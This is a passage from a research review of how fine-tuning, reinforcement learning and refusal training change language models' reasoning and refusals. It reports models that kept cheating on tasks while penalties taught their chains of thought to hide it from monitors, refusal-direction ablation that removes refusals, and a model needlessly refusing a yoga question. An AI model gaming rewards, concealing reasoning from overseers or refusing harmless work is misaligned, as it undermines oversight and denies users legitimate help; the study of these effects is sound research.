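| Llama-R1-8B | GSM8K | 93.8% | 58.6% | 100.0% | 85.9% | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 73.0% | 0.0% | 75.4% | 34.0% | 53.5% | 44.3% |
| Nemotron-7B | GSM8K | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 94.7% |

After ordinary training, three of the four models almost never wrote valid chains of thought on chemistry, though their accuracy had risen by roughly 20 to 25 points. A developer who checked only the answers would have considered the training a success. Twist and colleagues call this loss of valid chains reasoning-trace collapse. They also saw it in a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen3, and it happened faster at higher learning rates, which make each training step larger.

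The collapse also spread to subjects outside the training data, but Nemotron-7B kept nearly all its chains on GSM8K, and programming was less affected than mathematics in most cases. Qwen3-8B kept 96.3% of its chains on GSM8K when the software left out the block, compared with 60.2% when it inserted an empty one. Olmo-3-7B and Llama-R1-8B kept more of their chains with the empty block.

### What masking the empty block achieves

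If a model stops writing chains of thought because it has learned to write an empty block, masking that block should help, and it clearly did in two models. With the same data and empty block, masking raised the valid-reasoning rate on chemistry from zero to 81.4% for Qwen3-8B and from zero to 75.4% for Nemotron-7B. Both models kept nearly all their chains of thought on GSM8K.

Masking seems to have lowered these models' accuracy on chemistry by about ten points, but for Qwen3-8B nearly all of the drop came from chains it did not finish. Twist and colleagues count a response that breaks off mid-chain as wrong, because it has no usable answer. When the masked version of Qwen3-8B completed its chain, it was right 52.5% of the time, close to the ordinary version's 54.1%, which it achieved with no valid chains.

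Masking failed most clearly on Olmo-3-7B. The model wrote valid chains on 99.6% of GSM8K problems before training, but on only 69.3% after training with the mask and 52.5% when the mask also covered the question. The mask itself seems to have made things worse, because when the model trained on the same empty blocks without a mask, it kept 79.7% of its chains. Ordinary training left valid chains on only 44.9% of problems, but it used a different format for this model, so the table's comparison doesn't show that masking helped. Masking also had no benefit for Llama-R1-8B on GSM8K, because training on the empty block without a mask already preserved every chain.

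The mask stops the model from learning to write an empty block, but the model still reads the block and learns from the answer that follows. How much this changes the model's reasoning depends, as in the toy case, on how its reasoning and answers share weights, which can differ between models. The researchers do not know why Olmo-3-7B behaves differently. Most of its failed responses on GSM8K stopped partway through the reasoning, long before the length limit.

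As an alternative, the team had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, write a short chain of reasoning for about 90% of the chemistry questions, and trained the models on those chains as well as on the answers. Three of the models then wrote valid chains for at least 97.9% of chemistry questions. Olmo-3-7B did worse than under any other method, with 23.6% on chemistry and 21.9% on GSM8K.

### Losing the chain without losing the ability

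After ordinary training, Qwen3-8B wrote fewer valid chains on GSM8K, but it had not become worse at reasoning in writing. When it did write a valid chain, it was right 98.4% of the time. An AI judge rated 92% of a sample of these chains correct, compared with 94% before training.

The researchers' figures also show that almost all of Qwen3-8B's fall in accuracy came from chains that it began and did not finish. About 18% of its responses broke off mid-chain and so counted as wrong. Another 22% had an empty chain, and the model must have answered more than nine in ten of those correctly to reach its overall accuracy of 79.5%. Skipping the chain therefore did little harm, although the model may have skipped it mainly on easier problems.

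A model with an empty chain may also have written its reasoning in the final answer instead. The chemistry responses contained explanations, so training could have taught the models to do this. Qwen3-8B was already prone to it. Users can switch off its chain of thought, and *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) examined its answers to competition mathematics problems in that mode. The answers averaged 4,062 tokens, against 1,729 for an earlier Qwen model that does not write chains of thought. They also contained the word "wait" 646 times in total, a sign of the second thoughts one would expect in a chain.

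The modes with and without a chain of thought are not fully separate inside the network either. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that when Qwen3 models were trained by reinforcement learning with the chain switched off, their activations shifted towards those seen with it switched on.

Llama-R1-8B showed the opposite pattern to Qwen3-8B. After masked training, it wrote a valid chain for every GSM8K problem, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 71.7%. Measuring only the share of valid chains would have missed this drop, just as measuring only accuracy would have missed the collapse on chemistry.

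### Training a single decision

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) isolates the effect of training on an answer more clearly, because the answer is a single token. In its task, a model reads part of a discussion among several people and decides whether to speak now, perhaps to correct a false claim, or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice only about 13% of the time.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B with and without its chain of thought and scored it by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The F1 score for an action combines how often the model was right when it chose that action with how often it chose it when it should have. Macro-F1 averages the scores for speaking and for staying silent, so the rarer action counts as much as the more common one.

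| Qwen3-8B | Chain of thought | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Off | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Before training | On | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| After training on the decision | Off | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| After training on the decision | On | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |

Before training, the model needed its chain of thought to decide when to speak, and without one it spoke at almost every opportunity. After training on only the decision token, it did better without a chain of thought than the original model had done with one, mostly because it missed far fewer moments when it should have spoken. This training had taught it to make the decision with hidden computation alone.

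With the chain on, the trained model scored 0.367, well below the original's 0.536. Mendi and Bent interpret this as damage to the model's reasoning, and they report that prompting the model to reason, or writing the start of a chain for it, lowered its performance further. The error rates suggest that much of the drop came instead from the model becoming much more likely to speak. Before training, the model with its chain on spoke at 42% of the right moments and 23% of the wrong ones. Afterwards it spoke at 76% of the right moments and 62% of the wrong ones. The gap fell from 19 points to 14, but with 400 test cases, few of which called for speaking, that difference could easily be chance. The model's ability to tell the moments apart may therefore have changed little.

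A larger model, Qwen3-30B, did not show the same loss. With its chain of thought on, it scored 0.494 before training on the decision and 0.562 afterwards. It gained more with the chain of thought off, rising from 0.104 to 0.713.

The researchers then tried real loss masking, with a full chain of thought in every example. They had Qwen3-8B write its own chains, kept only those that ended in the correct decision, and trained the model on the decision with the chain masked. The model still wrote a chain about 99% of the time. This result was better than the one with empty blocks, probably because the model kept seeing its own normal reasoning before each answer.

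But its decisions didn't improve. Mendi and Bent attribute this to the choice of examples, all of which the model already got right. The toy case shows why such examples teach so little. Its gradient is $-(1-p)$, so an answer that already has a probability of 0.99 gives a gradient of size 0.01, a fiftieth of the size at 0.5. Including examples the model got wrong would give a stronger signal, but someone would have to supply a chain of thought that leads to the right decision, and the researchers wanted to avoid training on explanations written to fit a known answer.

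The masked model's macro-F1 fell to 0.357 when half the training examples called for speaking. Its AUROC, which measures only ranking, was 0.66 in that run, compared with 0.637 before training. The researchers therefore attribute the fall to a change in how readily the model speaks rather than to worse judgement. That fits most of the evidence, but macro-F1 also fell, to 0.455, when 13% of the training examples called for speaking, the same share as in the test. A mismatch between the two shares therefore can't fully explain the fall.

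### When the decision becomes readable

The two ways of deciding also differ inside the network. Mendi and Bent trained probes to read the model's decision from its activations. In the original model with its chain of thought on, a probe at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text of the conversation. The probes still did no better three quarters of the way through the chain, but at the end of the chain the AUROC rose to 0.976. In the model trained on the decision, with its chain off, a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997.

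The first result suggests that the original model actually decides late in its chain of thought. However, the model may have stated its decision explicitly by then, and the probe may be detecting that statement. The probes also found a modest early signal in complete conversations, rather than the short excerpts used for these figures.

The second result shows that the trained model can reach its decision before writing anything, as it must when the decision is the first thing it writes. The result doesn't show whether training also made the model decide early when it writes a chain of thought first. To find out, researchers would have to probe the trained model at the same point with the chain of thought switched on.

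### Can answers alone teach hidden reasoning?

Choosing whether to speak or stay silent may take only a few steps of hidden computation, so longer problems are a harder test of whether a model can learn to reason internally by imitating answers. In the Llama experiment described earlier, latent tokens made almost no difference when the model trained only on answers, although they should help by giving the network more passes for computation.

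A further comparison in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* helps explain why. It adds a method that replaces the written steps one at a time with latent tokens, while still training the model on the written steps that remain. The tests used school arithmetic and ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles that require applying several rules in a row. The arithmetic results are for GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

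| Training method | Logic puzzles | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no latent tokens | 78.6% | 18.7% |
| Answers only, with latent tokens | 78.6% | 18.3% |
| Written steps | 80.8% | 43.1% |
| Latent tokens that gradually replace written steps | 97.4% | 31.2% |

On the logic puzzles, latent tokens didn't help when the model trained only on answers, but they worked better than written reasoning when it first trained on steps. A lack of capacity for hidden reasoning therefore can't explain the failure, and the training signal is the more likely cause. The researchers measured the gradient that reached each of the six latent tokens from the answer, and found most of it at the first token and very little at the other five. Gradient does flow back from the answer, as the formula for the masked objective implies, but in this experiment it was too weak to train the model to do useful computation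 at the later tokens.

Networks can nevertheless learn some hidden reasoning from answers. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* trained small networks from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities. The training data included individual facts about every entity, but questions that combined several facts for only 900 of them. The test questions were about the other 100, so a network could not simply repeat a memorised answer.

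Networks trained only on answers correctly picked the largest or smallest of three entities 91% of the time, compared with 96% for networks trained on written steps. When sorting three entities, the answer-only networks scored 18%, compared with 92%. On questions that required following two relations in turn, such as from a person to their employer and then to the employer's city, they scored 0%, compared with 100%. But on the 900 familiar entities, the answer-only networks scored 100% at every task. High accuracy on familiar questions is therefore very weak evidence that a network has learned to reason internally.

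Where answer-only training did work, probes found signs of a real calculation. In the comparison task, they could not read the answer in the early layers, but it became steadily clearer towards the last layer. But networks trained on written steps often gave right answers after wrong chains of thought partway through training, and this mismatch was larger and lasted longer on harder tasks. They had found a shortcut to the answer before they learned to follow the steps, and the chain and the answer began to agree only later.

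In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to answer questions that link two, three or four facts, with no written steps. The networks could learn all three kinds, but the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of facts, and the number of layers they needed grew in proportion to it. Training in a planned order (a curriculum) reduced the need for data but did not remove it. With more data, the answer-only networks in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* might therefore have learned to answer the two-relation questions they failed, though that test was demanding because the entities had never appeared in any question that combined facts.

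## What do rewards and penalties on words do to reasoning?

Masked imitation changes the chain of thought only as a side effect. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the chain itself, so even a score based only on the final answer makes the chain that led to it more or less likely.

### How a score on the answer reaches the chain

Call the question $q$, the chain of thought $c$ and the final answer $a$. The model writes the chain first and the answer second, so the probability of the whole response is

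$$p_\theta(c,a \mid q) = p_\theta(c \mid q)\; p_\theta(a \mid q,c)$$

where $\theta$ again stands for all the weights. A rule gives the answer a score $R(a)$, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The aim of training is to raise the average score:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{c,a} p_\theta(c,a \mid q)\, R(a)$$

The score of a given answer does not depend on the weights, so only the probability has a gradient. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Together these give the policy gradient:

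$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(a)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid q) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid q,c)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the model's responses. The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid q)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the chain more likely, and the answer's score multiplies it. Masking the chain would delete this term, so training would change the chain only through side effects.

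As an example, suppose a model can attack a problem with two kinds of chain, and that it picks the first kind with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ is the logit, the number that the network computes for this choice. At $z = 0$ the two kinds are equally likely. The first leads to a rewarded answer 80% of the time and the second 40% of the time, so the average score is $0.8p + 0.4(1-p)$. Its gradient with respect to the logit is

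$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(0.8-0.4) = 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$$

One step of size 1 moves $z$ to 0.1 and $p$ to about 0.525. In the toy case for masked imitation, the chain's wording changed only because it shared a weight with the answer. Here $z$ controls only the choice of chain, and training on the answer still moves it. The second kind of chain often earns a reward, but it becomes less likely because it earns one less often than the average of 60%.

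Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, builds in this comparison with the average. The model writes a group of responses to the same question. The software subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, worked out what this does to sound and unsound reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of chains that are logically correct, and let correct chains lead to right answers with probability $\alpha$ and incorrect ones with probability $\beta$. In a large group, the average adjusted scores are

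$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for correct chains}, \qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for incorrect ones}$$

With the numbers from the example, these come to +0.41 and −0.41. Rewarding answers therefore makes correct reasoning more common if $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, which is usually true of a well-made mathematics problem. But if a trick passes the check more often than careful work does, rewarding answers reinforces the trick.

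### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The clearest case of answer rewards changing written reasoning is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a model that it had only pretrained and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it example chains of thought. An accuracy reward checked mathematical answers and ran programs through tests. A format reward of equal weight went to responses that put their reasoning between the right tags. The total reward therefore didn't depend only on the final answer, but neither part depended on what the reasoning said.

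Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (Older accounts such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) give 71.0%, the figure from before DeepSeek revised its paper.) Accuracy on the hardest level of another mathematics benchmark rose from about 55% to about 90%.

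The responses also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. The company attributes this to the model's own adaptation, but raising the length limit also contributed. DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the limit, and both length and accuracy jumped.

The content of the chains changed too. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest second thoughts or checking, including "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. Some of the increase may simply reflect longer responses, which have room for more of these words. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this rise as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink. But the largest spikes came around the time the limit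 doubled, and the extra room may have contributed.

Because the reward did not favour readable reasoning, the model also began to mix English and Chinese in its chains. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a direct reward for the share of words in the chain that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

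Training a model on scores of its final answers can also make it worse at reasoning. For general requests, DeepSeek used a second model to score how helpful the final text was, ignoring the chain of thought. In one run, the trained model learned to write text that scored higher and higher, while its performance on competitive programming problems fell. DeepSeek-R1's last round of reinforcement learning used such preference scores only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps.

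### Could the model already do it?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero clearly writes different chains of thought from the model it started as, but it is less clear that it can solve problems the earlier model could not. A model that gets 15.6% of problems right on one attempt may be able to solve many of the others, though only on rare attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then the chance of at least one success is

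$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises the first to 60% and lowers the second to zero. On a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 2% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a more than 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model never solves the second. Training has made the model much more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

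Yue and colleagues found this pattern on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with more attempts, typically tens or hundreds in mathematics. With 128 attempts, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points on one mathematics benchmark. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. The base model also gave the trained models' responses a high probability, although this check used only two problems.

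The paper contrasts this with distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's chains of thought. A distilled model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Imitating another model's reasoning can evidently add something that rewarding a model's own attempts did not.

### Lucky answers

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k counts lucky answers. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right number about 64% of the time. Their measure counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. When another language model judged the chains, a trained model with 32 billion weights scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

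Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the chains. For 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, they found at least one correct chain for 24. On AIME, they found one for five of six problems. Those samples are small, but programming results support the same conclusion, since a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. However, Wen and colleagues cite a different team whose trained model kept its lead on a programming benchmark. Guessing probably exaggerates how far base models catch up in mathematics, but it does not explain all of it.

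### When every attempt fails

Perhaps the trained models gained so little range because of how developers trained them. If all the responses in a GRPO group fail, each one's score equals the average, and the group contributes nothing to the gradient. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce a success in only about 1.6% of groups of 16. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) criticizes standard methods mainly for getting no signal from the problems that most need new reasoning. It proposes a curriculum, which can gradually bring such problems within reach.

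Training in stages appears to help. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used artificial families of problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies. After staged reinforcement learning, the model solved one family completely. The paper also cites ProRL, an earlier project in which prolonged training extended what a model could do on visual puzzles that its base model handled poorly.

With artificial problems like these, researchers can control what a model has seen before. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) went further and trained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything in its pretraining data. The data consisted of strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. One rule might replace "dff" with "b". During later reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter. It earned a reward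 only if it kept to the required format and ended on the right letter.

Responses could be at most 256 tokens long. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than that, so the model needed shortcuts. The base model solved 17.5% of 80 unseen problems in 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts.

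The researchers could check every step against the rules, so they could see how the model did this. At first it got better at applying single rules. From about iteration 5,000, it increasingly used combined steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could turn "bae" into "a" in one step. By about iteration 12,500, combined steps outnumbered single steps, and late in training most of them were shortcuts the model had found earlier.

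Selecting successful responses and imitating them, a method called rejection fine-tuning, worked less well. It helped more at the start but soon levelled off, and many of the shortcuts it taught were invalid. The researchers' explanation follows from the comparison within each group. Suppose that $n$ of $G$ responses succeed, and that some feature, such as a particular shortcut, appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the adjusted scores of the responses with that feature gives a total proportional to

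$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose 8 of 16 responses succeed, and an invalid step appears in 4 of the successes and 6 of the failures. GRPO makes the step less likely because its rate is 0.25 lower among the successes than among the failures. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the successes, including the 4 that contain the invalid step.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model again found valid compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variable names and on a type of circuit that had never required them in training.

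These results weaken the argument that reinforcement learning cannot add ability because it can only reinforce what a model already writes. Each training update has that limit, but it also changes what the model is likely to write next. Once the parts of a chain are common, a chain that was extremely unlikely at the start can appear often enough for training to reinforce it. The parts still came from pretraining. When the researchers varied the pretraining data, they found that the shortcuts depended on whether the model had already learned to string single reasoning steps together.

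### What ordinary training adds

Ordinary training may produce few new strategies, even though experiments built to reveal them have succeeded. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, with the reasoning models they were trained from. Every comparison used a fixed token limit and eight attempts per problem. Yang divided each gain in accuracy into three parts. Finishing is the part due to answering before the limit, and reliability is the part due to being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain on problems that the original model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss on problems that the newly trained model finished but got wrong in all eight.

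With limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the changes, and much of this was because the original models needed more tokens. On problems where the trained models did better within 4,000 tokens, the original models scored 44% and the trained models 68%, but the original models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. Where the original model already had enough tokens, most of the gain was in reliability.

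Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Eight failed attempts by the base model are weak evidence that a problem is beyond it, so this figure could easily be too high. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up when he sampled again or read the solutions. One of the physics sets contained only problems that a base model could sometimes solve, which limited the reach he could measure there. But Yang also tested 671 physics problems without that filter, and reach was small there too.

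*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a single small model. It examined 29 grade-school problems that the model, when always picking the most likely token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. With random sampling, the untrained model solved 23.5% of them on a single attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly improved the format of the answers, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

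### A few different words

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ability more dependable, it may do so by changing relatively few token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this by running Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a version trained with reinforcement learning. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, and the base model's token everywhere else. The table gives average accuracy on 120 AIME problems.

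| Who chose the tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same opening, with the base model's favourite token wherever the two models disagreed | 14.74% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed | 18.44% |
| Trained model alone | 19.32% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain, and the word "Alright", which the trained model usually began with, recovered about a third. The mixture also kept more of the base model's range, solving 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts each, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

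*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) argues that short cues can trigger reasoning in base models because the training data associate those cues with it. When the researchers replaced a cue in the training data with an arbitrary token, that token came to trigger reasoning instead. "Alright" may therefore work because it tends to come before careful reasoning in the model's training data.

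However, changing a few words can have large effects. Each token borrowed from the trained model became part of the text the base model read next, and the mixed responses were almost twice as long as the base model's own. The experiment also needed the whole trained model to choose each borrowed token. It measured how much the models' written choices differed, but not how much training had changed the hidden computation behind them.

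Two studies examined the hidden computation more directly. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights to play noughts and crosses. Reinforcement learning neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts, but it changed which features were most prominent in the middle layers. The measurements could have missed processing that the models built up only while writing a chain of thought. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* studied a 1.5-billion-weight model. Removing a small set of features related to arithmetic greatly lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics, but adding those features to the untrained model restored only a small part of the gain from training.

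On balance, rewarding answers seems mostly to make existing ability more reliable, at least in the models tested, though longer or carefully staged training can build new procedures from familiar steps. The largest models in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Yang had 32 billion weights. Leading developers train far larger models, probably for much longer, so these results are a weak guide to how much reinforcement learning adds to those models.

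### Penalties on the chain of thought

A reward for right answers lets a model write any chain of thought that leads to them, while a penalty on the chain of thought acts directly on its wording. This happened in the small Google run described earlier, where the chain of thought came to mention less of the model's cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that this pressure was accidental, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning.

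According to figures that Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), cheating vocabulary fell by 61%, signs of cheating rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of cheating track actual cheating, then for every 100 instances at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose roughly fourfold, from about 11 to about 46. The number mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80, a much smaller drop than the fall in vocabulary. The model apparently still disclosed most of its cheating but used fewer of the usual words for it. A monitor that searched for those words would have lost more of its effectiveness than one that read for meaning.

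Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring process could no longer see the chain of thought. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant throughout that run, so ordinary training on the answers did not reduce them. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. The comparison, as Cheng quotes it, covers only the mentions, so the 26% rise in signs of cheating may have come from the penalty or from the usual rewards for passing a test by any means.

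The direction of the result is unsurprising given how the policy gradient works, because the penalty lowered the score of responses that discussed a shortcut, but a shortcut that worked could still earn the reward for a right answer. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The size of the effect may differ in other models. Cheng points out that Gemini models, even the weaker ones, have more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models do, which could make it easier for them to leave things out.

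OpenAI had already studied such a penalty deliberately. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a second model could read the chain of thought of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and catch it cheating on coding tasks. This could work far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs, even when the monitor was a weaker model. But when the researchers penalised a model for what the monitor found, the model kept cheating and its chain of thought stopped revealing it. Google's accident is valuable partly because nobody designed it to produce this result.

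DeepSeek has disclosed that it deliberately included the chain of thought when it scored DeepSeek-R1's responses for safety, to catch harmful content anywhere in them. It scored only the final text for helpfulness. The safety score creates an incentive similar to the one in Google's run, because a model can raise that score by changing what it writes in its reasoning.

A penalty can have this effect even if it isn't specific to cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained openly available models with a KL penalty, a standard term that discourages a model from drifting far from its original word choices. The models still learned to cheat, but their chains of thought described real attempts to solve the problem, possibly because the original model would usually have written about solving the problem, so such text incurred a smaller penalty.

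The Frontier Model Forum advises against training chains of thought to look nice. Following that advice would rule out the most direct pressure on them, but in small experiments, models penalized only for their visible answers have also mentioned less in their chains of thought.

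## What does refusal training change inside the network?

Developers train a model to decline dangerous requests by giving it refusals to imitate or by scoring the replies it writes. Either way, the model might learn to write refusals while the rest of its processing stays much the same. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether this happens by comparing models before and after training and by intervening on their activations. Much of the debate is about whether the change is "shallow". That can mean that the change affects only the start of a reply or that it alters little of the network's processing, and a change can be shallow in one sense but not the other.

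### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two chat models with their base models. The chat models refused in very similar language. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

To find out where in a reply the models differ, the researchers had another model write a harmful answer to each instruction. They fed these answers to the chat model and the base model, and at each token they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the next one. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

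$$D_k = \sum_v P_k(v)\,\log\frac{P_k(v)}{Q_k(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over every possible next token. $P_k(v)$ is the probability the chat model gives $v$ at position $k$, given the instruction and the answer so far, and $Q_k(v)$ is the base model's probability. If the two distributions are identical, the divergence is zero.

Suppose a reply can begin only with "I" or "Sure". If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90, the divergence is about 1.99. If, later in the reply, the chat model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the base model gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is about 0.005.

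For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its next words much as the base model did. Training seems to have worked mainly by making harmful openings unlikely. That is enough to make the whole answer unlikely, because

$$p(\text{answer}) = p(\text{first token}) \times p(\text{rest} \mid \text{first token})$$

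and the product is close to zero if the first factor is, even if training leaves the second factor alone.

The base models could already continue a refusal that someone else had started. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but starting its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the figure to 2.1%. Safety training could therefore reduce harmful answers just by teaching the model to begin its reply with a refusal.

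Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than that. Example refusals don't start with a paragraph of harmful text. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never gets a low score for continuing a harmful opening, because it almost never writes one.

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples, many of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before turning into a refusal. They masked the harmful part, so the model learned to write only the refusal. The divergence at later tokens rose. When a reply already contained 40 harmful tokens, the original model went on to give a harmful answer 57.0% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the retrained model. The shallowness evidently came from the training data, not from a limit of the model.

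Fine-tuning on harmless data provides further evidence that the opening tokens matter. Training the same chat model to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. The rate was only 3.2% when training included a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and constrained later tokens weakly. The summaries were almost as good as those from training without the penalty.

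These results concern the final answer, and KL divergence can't show how much hidden computation produced a changed token. A network might assess a request through dozens of layers and express the result in one word, "Sorry". The divergence would peak only at that word, just as it would if the model had learned a reflex.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked inside 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They recorded activations while each model read 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the tokens that come between the instruction and the reply. Then they subtracted one average from the other, much as Cox and colleagues later did for "yes" and "no" answers:

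$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x$$

where $x$ is the list of activations for one instruction. If each list had only three numbers, and the averages were (4, 1, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 1, 2) for harmless ones, the difference would be (3, 0, 0). Features such as length vary within both groups and tend to cancel out, while anything that differs systematically between the groups remains. The researchers calculated a difference for every layer and token position. On a separate set of instructions, they chose the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

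This refusal direction causally affected refusals in every model. Removing it from the activations made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Refusal therefore depends on internal computation that happens before the first word of the reply. Although the control is simple, the processing that determines how far the activations move along the direction could be elaborate, and the experiment does not measure it. The experiment also does not show what safety training added, because the researchers extracted their directions only from models that had already received it.

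A single direction also now looks too simple to explain refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that families of directions can control it. Needless refusals of harmless requests may use different directions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that the direction for these refusals diverges from the one for harmful requests, varies from layer to layer, and takes more dimensions to describe.

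### A wrapper around old abilities

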